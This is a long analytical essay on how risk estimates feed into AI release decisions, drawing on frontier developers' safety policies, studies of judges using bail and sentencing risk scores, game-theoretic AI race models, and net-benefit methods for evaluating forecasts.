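A risk report that covers a model above the threshold must also get an outside review if it omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version of the report and publishes comments on it.

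Anthropic promises to delay development or release only in certain circumstances. If it has a model past this threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe before it proceeds. If all of its competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their precautions. In other cases it may pause but has not promised to. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter and include protection against malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive, but it says that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

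So moving from 1.97 to 2.03 would have brought more scrutiny and more work on safeguards, with a delay only if the facts about competitors also justified one. Some of that work had already started. Anthropic had launched the ambitious security projects by April, and METR had been examining the company since August. When Anthropic announced the crossing in November, it said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

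No public evidence shows that the estimate of "less than 2" led to a worse decision. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, and nobody has identified a release that Anthropic would have delayed, or a harm that it would have prevented, if it had declared the crossing earlier. An earlier declaration might have sped up some of the safeguards, but how much that would have helped is unknown. The case does show how an estimate could lead to a worse decision, because this one was near the threshold, its range was wide, and much of the evidence was about the past.

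### Whether to keep the line fixed

A fixed threshold commits a developer before it knows which answer will suit it. A company with an estimate of 1.97 can always find a reason to treat the figure as slightly too high, and if it can also move the threshold, it has two ways to avoid crossing it. The threshold of 2 also gave Anthropic more reason to publish an estimate, and gave outsiders a definite standard to hold it to. Under a policy of gradual adjustment, a company could fall behind a little at a time without ever reaching a point where it had to explain itself.

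But keeping the February version would have committed Anthropic to very little, because the wording had two possible meanings and the company could have chosen between them when it had to apply the threshold. Tests also become less useful over time, as the quick biology tests did, and a threshold that depends on one becomes less effective unless someone revises it.

The timing of a revision deserves more suspicion than the revision itself. The July wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report, and made the threshold harder to meet when Anthropic's estimate was just below 2. That looks bad, although Anthropic's explanation is coherent, and four months later the company declared that it had met the stricter version. If a developer reports its estimate under both the old and new wordings, outsiders can at least see whether the revision changed the result.

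## Bail decisions: better predictions in the hands of judges

A risk estimate changes nothing unless the person making the decision acts on it. American courts offer some of the best evidence on how often that happens, because many give judges a statistical estimate of a defendant's risk but leave the decision to them.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home, and often requires bail, money the defendant must post to leave jail. Judges are legally supposed to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe, so the decision depends heavily on predicting what the defendant will do if released.

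In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) simulated what would happen if an algorithm decided whom to jail. They trained it on past cases from New York City, but court records show only how released defendants behaved, so they couldn't tell directly how the jailed ones would have behaved. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers therefore used the defendants whom only lenient judges release to get some idea of how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

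In simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by 42% without increasing crime. These figures assume that the algorithm's ranking decides every case, but real courts give the ranking to a judge.

### Kentucky: the same scores with new advice

Kentucky has used risk scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, but a law that took effect in June 2011 gave them a much larger role. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied its effects in 2018 using records of more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

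The effect on who left jail was smaller still. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the new advice, but it rose by only 4. Stevenson also found that the extra releases came with more missed court hearings.

A comparison of the years before and after a law can pick up other changes that happened at the same time. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reduced this problem by comparing defendants who were covered by the new advice with those who were not. She used about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when Kentucky calculated its scores the same way throughout.

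The score came from a simple checklist, mostly about criminal history, and had a maximum of 24 points. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and gave the risk level, which was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more. The judge then decided within a few minutes. From June 2011, the law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override this recommendation by giving the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation about high-risk defendants, so Albright used them as the comparison group.

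The recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to release a low- or moderate-risk defendant without requiring money, an increase of 10 to 15 percentage points. Judges already knew the risk levels, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if they had cared only about the prediction.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, but can share the blame with the legislature if the law recommended release. In her model, a judge weighs the personal downside of jailing someone against the personal downside of a release that goes wrong. Suppose that these downsides are 1 and 5 units, and that requiring money always keeps the defendant in jail. The judge will then require money when the risk of misconduct is above 1/5, or 20%. If the recommendation halves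 the blame for a bad release, the threshold rises to 1/2.5, or 40%. The judge will now release a defendant with a 30% risk without requiring money, even though the risk estimate hasn't changed.

The legislature had asked for a much bigger change than it got. The law advised against requiring money from defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up about 90% of the total, while judges had previously released only 32% of all defendants without requiring money. Albright calculates that advice matching the judges' existing habits would have covered only scores below 4, instead of below 14. Her estimates imply that judges still required money in roughly half of the cases in which the law advised against it.

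Albright's result is compatible with Stevenson's much smaller effect on releases, because some defendants whom judges excused from paying bail would presumably have paid it and been released anyway. Albright's data also end in 2013, before much of the fading that Stevenson observed.

### Virginia: different people in prison, no fewer crimes

Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing, which has more aims than bail does. The state wanted to free up prison beds for violent offenders by keeping the lowest-risk 25% of eligible nonviolent offenders out of prison or jail. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences on their likelihood of another felony conviction within three years. If the score was below a cutoff, the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative such as probation or a shorter jail term.

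*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) uses the state's felony sentencing records to evaluate the policy in two ways. It compares offenders just above the cutoff with offenders just below it, who were otherwise very similar. It also compares how outcomes changed for people eligible for scoring with how they changed for people who were not, over the two years before and after scoring began.

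The scores clearly influenced sentences. People just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for an alternative to jail or prison.

Overall, the policy did not reduce incarceration. Judges seem to have treated an empty box as a reason to be stricter, so longer sentences for people with high scores offset the shorter ones for people with low scores. Keeping riskier people locked up for longer could still have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. In their main comparison, the share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point. In a few alternative analyses, new felony charges fell after five or seven years, but average sentences had also become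 slightly longer, which would reduce crime even if the scores were useless.

The scores' influence faded faster than in Kentucky. The gap in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders. It could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet people convicted of rape then became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac think judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score, which is the same kind of cover that Albright describes.

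### Why the predictions achieved so little

Some judges ignored the scores. In a survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half said they always or almost always considered the results for nonviolent offenders, and one remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". Neglect is a good explanation for the later years, but not for the first two, when the scores changed many sentences without reducing crime. Even the courts that responded most to the scores saw no detectable fall in reoffending.

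The decline in judges' use of the risk scores is also hard to interpret, because a judge who jails a high-risk defendant never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Judges may therefore have abandoned the scores without much evidence about their accuracy.

Another explanation is that judges were pursuing goals the score left out. The best evidence is how they treated young offenders. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime. Being under 30 added 13 points to Virginia's score, while five or more previous terms in jail or prison added 9. But courts have traditionally seen young people as less blameworthy, and judges gave alternatives to offenders under 23 about 6 to 7 percentage points more often than to older offenders with the same score and recommended sentence. They were also more lenient with women and with the unemployed.

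Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, compared with an actual rise of 4 points. In the version published in 2024, they conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. A more accurate forecast of reoffending cannot settle whether that is a better result, because the answer depends on how bad it is to imprison a 19-year-old.

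One possible explanation is that judges departed from the scores selectively and made worse decisions when they did. In Virginia, among people not recommended for an alternative, Black offenders were about 3 percentage points less likely to receive one than white offenders with similar scores and recommended sentences. In Kentucky, Black defendants benefited less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. Albright attributes this mainly to differences between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

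*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) directly tested the quality of judges' overrides in bail decisions. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. In the thousand-model example, a release committee that overruled half of the warnings at random lost half of the forecast's value. According to Albright, the same researchers found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

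The evidence supports different explanations in the two settings. In Virginia, the result was disappointing at least partly because judges pursued other goals, and the scores mattered less later because judges used them less. In bail, where the law gives judges fewer legitimate goals, the study of overrides points to bad judgment. Bad judgment is hard to distinguish from the pursuit of other goals, because a judge who releases a teenager out of mercy will look inaccurate to a researcher who counts only misconduct.

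The scores may also have told judges little they didn't already know. Virginia's score explained less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended, and a more sophisticated machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built did no better. Both models could still sort people by risk, with the reoffending rate about 14 percentage points higher in the riskiest tenth than in the safest. But nobody measured how well Virginia's judges could have sorted the same people without the scores. The study is therefore weak evidence that judges wasted predictions much better than their own, and it doesn't show that the scores made decisions worse overall.

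### When an override is right

A judge should override a score when they know something important that the score does not include. Suppose an algorithm gives a defendant a 10% risk of fleeing, and the judge requires money bail at 20% or above. The judge then learns that the defendant has just bought a one-way ticket abroad. If buying such a ticket is nine times as common among people who flee as among people who don't, the odds of flight rise from 1:9 to 9:9, which is a 50% risk, and the judge is right to override the score. If the judge instead notices that the defendant looks nervous, and people who return to court look nervous as often as people who flee, the risk is still 10% and overriding the score would be a mistake.

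Some judges do seem to have useful knowledge. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, the remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it, and there were signs that they used relevant private information more and reacted less to dramatic events. Ending all judges' discretion would lose the benefit of these overrides. But most judges' overrides did no better than chance, so a judge's confidence is not enough to justify an override.

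In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs of such knowledge by checking whether judges departed from the official score in the direction of the researchers' own machine-learning score. The judges did not, but this is only a partial test, because the machine-learning score used court records and would miss anything a judge learned from talking to the defendant.

### Who decides whether to release a model

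AI developers also leave the final decision to people. Anthropic's 2025 rule-out standard specified which way its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer should lean when in doubt, but a better estimate could change a release decision only if it changed their judgment.

Outsiders often cannot tell who has this power at other companies. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve policies they examined used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer's. The median company scored zero on this criterion.

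The pressures on these executives differ from those on judges. The public notices when a judge releases someone who commits a crime, but rarely when a judge jails someone needlessly, so judges have a reason to be too strict. An AI company loses revenue as soon as it delays a model, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. If a low risk estimate also protects executives from blame, as a low score seems to have done for judges, it could make them more willing to release a model than the estimate justifies.

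It would be very hard to tell whether executives' overrides are any good. Albright had about 131,000 bail decisions from little more than two years in one state, whereas a frontier developer makes only a few major releases a year. Suppose a company's leaders are right in 60% of the cases where they overrule their risk assessors. Researchers would need about 190 such cases, with known outcomes, to have a good chance of distinguishing that record from coin flips. At two overrides a year, collecting them would take almost a century. If the leaders hold a model back, nobody sees what its release would have done, just as nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

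Before leaders overrule an estimate, a developer can still ask them to write down which fact they know that the assessors did not, or which goal they are putting ahead of the risk. The reason needs more detail than "flight risk" so that other people can check the fact or argue about the goal without waiting for a catastrophe.

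## Competing developers: accurate estimates that make everyone less careful

Executives who overrule a warning might justify it by saying that a rival will release a similar model anyway. Competition can also change the effect of a better estimate. Good's theorem, that someone who uses free information well cannot expect to lose by it, applies to a single decision maker and not to several who react to one another.

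Suppose two developers are racing, and winning is worth 10 to either. Half the time they are level, and half the time one is so far ahead that it is certain to win. Each can be careful or cut corners. If they are level and only one cuts corners, that one wins; if both do or neither does, each has an even chance. Each developer that cuts corners also creates a risk of an accident, which lowers *both* developers' expected payoffs by 3.

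If neither developer knows whether they are level, both are careful. Cutting corners would gain a developer 5 only when they are level, which is half the time, so the average gain of 2.5 is less than the 3 it would lose. If both know, they cut corners whenever they are level, because the gain of 5 then exceeds the loss of 3.

| | Average result for A | Average result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows whether they are level | 5 | 5 |
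| Only A knows | 6 | 1 |
| Both know | 2 | 2 |

Finding out is worth 1 to each developer, whether or not the other finds out. So both find out, and each ends up with 2 instead of 5. A developer that finds out can still act as if it had not, as Good's proof requires, but it cannot make its rival do the same.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

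A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. It depends on what the teams know:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that is more than 1.
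- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks.
- **Everyone knows every team's capability.** The winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. The second team would have to give up all its safety just to draw level.

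The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows anything | Teams know their own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Knowing rivals' capabilities as well can raise or lower the risk compared with knowing only one's own. If teams know only their own capability, the winner takes big risks only if every team is weak, whereas if they know everyone's, the winner takes big risks whenever it has a close rival.

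Today's developers test their own models extensively, so complete ignorance is not a realistic option for them, and the last two columns are the relevant comparison. Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

In this model, teams also learn only about capability, because each is assumed to know already exactly how dangerous its choices are. In practice, one announcement can reveal both capability and risk. When OpenAI announced that Astra met its Critical threshold for hacking, it informed the public of a danger and also revealed its progress to rivals.

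### Adding luck to the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. The chance that the state with the higher score wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where m is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m = 1, 77% if m = 6 and 98% if m = 20. As m increases further, the model approaches the original one.

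In both models, complete ignorance is never riskier than knowing only one's own capability. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that also knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only if both decisiveness and enmity are high. In their main example, with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, this happens when m is above 6. Even then, the increase can be tiny. With no luck at all, the original model's formulas give a risk of 49.5% whether or not developers also know their rival's capability.

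When luck helps decide the race, public knowledge of each side's capability becomes safer. Cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, even for a close rival, so both sides become much more careful. States that know only their own capability respond less to luck, because the weak ones still fear that they are behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. But accurate information did not stop the build-up once it had started. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the example is weak evidence for the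 theory.

Both models also assume that states or teams choose their safety level once, that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and that only the winner can cause one. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser cause a disaster too, both sides became less careful, because each got only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

The effect of a large lead also depends on the model. In the original model, a large lead makes the race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a model by Stafford and colleagues, which lets the race unfold over time, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Accurate news that a rival is far behind is therefore not always reassuring.

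### A danger smaller than the firms feared

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more directly relevant to risk estimates because the firms in its model respond to the size of the danger. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only if at least one firm gets ahead of safety research.

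The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, staying level with safety research. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. In the simplest version, the risk is the same however far ahead of safety research the firms get:

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
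- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.
- In between, both are equilibria.

Suppose that α is 20% a year, β is 10% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The two cut-offs are then 5% and 10% a year. If both firms believe that getting ahead of safety research would create a 12% yearly risk, they pace themselves and the actual risk is zero. Then a better study shows the risk would be only 4% a year. The firms start racing, which creates about a one in three chance of a disaster within ten years.

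The new estimate is accurate and the firms use it sensibly. If they discount future profits at 30% a year, racing is worth about 4% more to them than pacing, even allowing for the disaster. But they count only their own lost profits, and a disaster would harm many other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace themselves more readily if they took any of the harm to others into account.

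Pacing also requires that the firms can check on each other. In another version of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. The longer they stay hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices. With the numbers above, pacing remains possible if capabilities stay hidden for up to about three and a half years when the yearly risk is 8%, but only up to about ten and a half months when it is 6%.

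In this model, knowing about a rival's capabilities makes everyone safer, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it often makes everyone less safe. The results differ because the firms in this model can respond to each other over time. A firm that sees its rival holding back can keep holding back too, and the prospect of a race discourages both from speeding up. The teams in the earlier model choose only once, so they can't reward restraint.

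### What developers have written about their rivals

OpenAI has a clause about rivals in its *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may make the change only if:

- it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
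- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism when it appeared in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions prevent developers from removing safeguards entirely, but allow them to weaken safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer. Suppose three developers block 95%, 90% and 50% of dangerous requests. If the first two have this clause, the third condition would let both fall to just above 50%. Only the condition about overall risk might stop them, but if attackers can already use the third developer's model, each of the first two might correctly conclude that lowering its own safeguards would make little difference.

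OpenAI may have changed the clause since then. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it also paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it worked on the new version and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version on 1 September, when it announced its assessment of Astra.

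The appendix on competitors in Anthropic's policy instead lists cases in which Anthropic would become *more* careful. Version 3.4, from July 2026, includes the two promises to delay, which cover cases where Anthropic has a clear lead or where all its competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any much better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if it can do so at no greater cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

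Neither promise to delay applies when other developers have highly capable models and at least one of them is careless. In that situation, a company also has the strongest incentive to argue that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### Five releases, each below the limit

Suppose the background risk of a catastrophe is 1%, and a developer may release a model if its marginal risk (the risk the release adds) is below 0.5 percentage points. Five developers release models one after another, and each correctly estimates that its model adds 0.4 points. Every release is below the limit, but the total risk rises from 1% to 3%.

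More accurate estimates would not change anything, because the estimates were already exact. Comparing each release with the current background risk would make matters worse, because an equally dangerous model would look safer if it came later. The first release raises the existing risk by 40%, but the fifth raises it by only about 15%.

The rise to 3% may be justified. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and a developer loses 0.5 by holding back a model. If all of the developer's loss is also a loss to society, the five releases cause an expected loss of 2 and avoid a loss of 2.5, so they are worth the risk. But part of what a developer loses is business that goes to its rivals, which is not a loss to society as a whole. If that part is 0.3 of the 0.5, society would lose only 1 if all five models were held back, and all five releases are mistakes.

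The problem is worse when attackers need only one capable model, from any developer. The table compares this case, where the models are substitutes, with the one above.

| | Risks add up | Models are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk if nobody releases | 1% | 1% |
| Total risk if one developer releases | 1.4% | 3% |
| Total risk if all five release | 3% | 3% |
| Reduction if one developer holds back and four release | 0.4 points | 0 points |
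| Reduction if all five hold back | 2 points | 2 points |

If the models are substitutes and each developer expects the other four to release theirs, each correctly estimates that its own release adds no risk. All five release their models, and the risk triples.

### The case for using marginal risk

In the substitutes case, a developer that holds back alone gives up the benefits of its model and prevents no harm. Marginal risk is the right measure for that decision because it describes the difference the decision makes. Anthropic makes the same kind of argument when it raises the concern that the least careful developers would set the pace if the others paused, although every developer can tell itself that it is one of the careful ones.

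A limit on total risk also has a flaw, because it would give developers a reason to hurry. If the limit were 2%, the first two developers in the example could release their models but the third could not, even though its model is no more dangerous than theirs.

But a developer can measure its marginal risk correctly only if it knows what its rivals would do in response. Suppose the risks add up, and there is a 10% chance that the other four would hold back if one developer did so publicly. Holding back then reduces the risk by

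0.4 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.56 points

on average, which is above the 0.5-point limit. A chance of just over 6% is enough to change the decision. On the other hand, if customers would switch to a rival with weaker safeguards, holding back prevents less than 0.4 points. Both effects depend on other companies' plans, which a developer usually knows much less about than its own model.

### Why absolute risk belongs in the report too

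A developer can base its decision on marginal risk and still tell the public how large the total risk is. Anthropic requires its risk reports to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. In August 2026, for example, it rated the overall risk from biological and chemical weapons as low but not negligible.

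Anthropic has further rules for when industry-wide risk is high and the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it would add little to that risk. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its small contribution to the risk is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, instead of just the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

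These rules make the marginal argument harder to use quietly, but they don't limit the total risk. In the example, all five developers could publish honest reports and the total would still reach 3%. Reporting helps only if someone adds up the risks and can act on the result. Adding them up is difficult when companies describe risks in words such as "low" and "very low" instead of numbers.

Detailed reports can also help rivals go faster. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's pace of research for this reason. But redactions make it harder for developers to check on each other, and Fudenberg and Koh find that this makes pacing harder to sustain. Developers could ease this conflict by showing the details to a trusted outsider instead of to competitors.

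Some developers now want to make these decisions together. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported the idea, and an open letter signed by over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would need. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by companies with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier.

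In the five-developer example, a regulator could keep the total risk at 2% by allowing each developer to add 0.2 points, which would require each to halve the risk from its model. No developer would gain by releasing first or have to hold back alone. But the regulator would have to decide how to divide the allowance and how much to leave for newcomers. Critics already warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that are ahead.

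## Setting the threshold and testing the estimate together

A regulator that divided a risk allowance among developers would need a way to tell whether a developer's estimates lead to good release decisions. It could use net benefit, which is medical researchers' counterpart to decision loss.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Suppose a decider acts on every case at or above a threshold t. The true positives (TP) are the dangerous cases among them, and the false positives (FP) are the harmless ones. With N cases in all,

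net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

The weight t/(1 − t) is the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss avoided by catching a harm. At a 5% threshold, that ratio is 5 to 95, so each false alarm offsets 5/95 of the benefit of catching one harm.

In the thousand-model example, forecaster A's estimates lead the developer to hold back 100 models, 10 of which would have done serious harm. The net benefit is 0.010 − 0.090 × 0.05/0.95, or 0.0053, compared with 0 for releasing everything and −0.0326 for holding everything back. A's estimates are therefore worth as much as stopping 5.3 harmful models with no false alarms. Each harmful model stopped is worth 95, so the total is the 500 by which A beat the other forecasters.

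Plain accuracy, the share of correct decisions, ranks the options the other way. Releasing everything is right for 98.1% of the models, and following A for 90.1%. Accuracy was still the most common measure at two of the three machine learning conferences covered by *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025), which used an AI model to review 2,610 conference papers.

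A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, both for a forecaster and for the two policies that need no forecast, acting on every case and acting on none. The table gives three points on the curves for the forecasters in the example. Releasing everything (acting on none) has a net benefit of 0 at every threshold.

| Threshold | Hold back everything | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
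| 2% | −0.0010 | −0.0010 | 0 | 0.0082 |
| 5% | −0.0326 | 0.0053 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | −0.1541 | −0.0059 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers call a model harmful at a threshold if it does worse there than the better of the two simple policies. A is harmful at thresholds between 1.9% and 4%, where a developer who follows it would hold back everything, and between 10% and 25%, where the developer would hold back models worth releasing. B matches the better simple policy at every threshold. Calibrated forecasts are never harmful in this sense.

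Miscalibration has the same effect in medicine. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) describes simulations from 2015 in which Van Calster and Vickers made models harmful by miscalibrating them. It also cites a real case in which the Framingham score overestimated heart risk among patients in British general practices, and using it was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and above.

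### Scores for the thresholds people might use

Calculating net benefit requires a threshold. People often can't agree on one, but they may still agree on a range. Flores and colleagues give an example from criminal justice. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim implies that convicting an innocent person is 10 times as bad as freeing a guilty one. Benjamin Franklin's figure was 100, and the median American law student in a survey about burglary said 5. These ratios put the threshold for conviction at 91%, 99% and 83%, so nobody using them needs a forecast that performs well at a threshold of 40%.

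Since every proper scoring rule averages decision losses over thresholds, as Schervish proved, one solution is to average only over the plausible ones. Flores and colleagues give a quick way to do this with the Brier score. Replace every forecast below the range with its lower end and every forecast above it with its upper end, then calculate the Brier score. Subtract the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same treatment. Half the difference, divided by the width of the range, is the average decision loss. (They leave out the halving, which does not affect rankings.)

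The choice of range matters a great deal. The table shows how much more loss would result, across 1,000 models, from using each forecaster's estimates than from knowing the true risks. Here, harm is always a loss of 100, and the loss from precaution varies with the threshold.

| Thresholds averaged | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 153 | 36 | 18 |
| 3% to 8% | 450 | 450 | 320 |
| 4% to 8% | 0 | 400 | 400 |

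Moving the bottom of the range by one percentage point changes whether A comes first or joint last. A developer that chose the range after seeing the forecasts could get whichever ranking it wanted, so it should fix the range beforehand.

Bounded scores have also helped to settle a dispute in medicine. In 2017 Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued that the Brier score cannot measure a model's usefulness to doctors, because it covers thresholds that no doctor would use. They compared it with net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%, and preferred net benefit. Flores and colleagues agreed with the criticism but attributed the problem to the range of thresholds rather than the score. When they reran the comparison with a bounded Brier score, its rankings closely matched those of net benefit at 5%, except where net benefit changed a lot between thresholds. They also proved that the two measures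 are closely related, with net benefit at a threshold t equal to the base rate minus L/(1 − t), where L is the decision loss.

One difference between net benefit and the Brier score remains after averaging over thresholds. Net benefit gives a caught case the same value for everyone, while the Brier score fixes the loss from a missed case and lets the burden of precaution vary. Flores and colleagues think the Brier score's approach better describes patients who all want to survive prostate cancer but disagree about the side effects of treatment. It also fits people who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be but disagree about the value of a prompt release. The choice makes little difference at thresholds below 10%, though, because the two weightings differ by a factor of 1 − t, which is then between 0.9 and 1.

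Researchers can also account for the losses when they fit a model, instead of checking its decisions afterwards. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) choose a model's coefficients to maximise net benefit over a set of thresholds, because a model can be well calibrated overall and still be imprecise near the threshold. They prove that a model fitted this way can then be calibrated on its training data without reducing its net benefit on that data. But the method learns from known outcomes, and one of their examples uses records of 150,000 borrowers.

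### Predicting the loss in advance

A developer may also want to predict the losses from a release rule before adopting it. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* that calibration on average is not enough for this. They study forecasts of a quantity, where the decision depends on whether the forecast falls above or below a cutoff. A decider can predict the loss from any such rule exactly when the forecasts are threshold-calibrated. Their algorithm turns an uncalibrated forecaster into a threshold-calibrated one. In tests on hospital scheduling and resource allocation, it improved the predictions of loss without making the decisions worse.

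For yes-or-no outcomes, it is enough for the forecasts on each side of the threshold to be right on average. A fails this test badly. Its estimates imply that the 5% rule will lose 4,100, but the rule actually loses 1,400. C's estimates imply a loss of 1,300, but the actual loss is 1,900. B's estimates imply exactly the 1,900 it loses, although its decisions are no better than C's. Passing the test therefore guarantees an accurate prediction of the loss, but not good decisions.

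### Moving the threshold to allow for error

A developer that expects its estimates to be somewhat wrong could move the threshold instead of correcting the estimates. Rothblum and Yona assume that the developer knows the right threshold t for accurate estimates and a limit α on the error, but not the error's direction. They look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best fixed threshold in hindsight.

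If α is the largest possible error in any stated probability, the answer for low thresholds is:

- When t is at least α, keep the threshold at t.
- When t is between α/2 and α, lower it to 2t − α.
- When t is below α/2, take precautions in every case.

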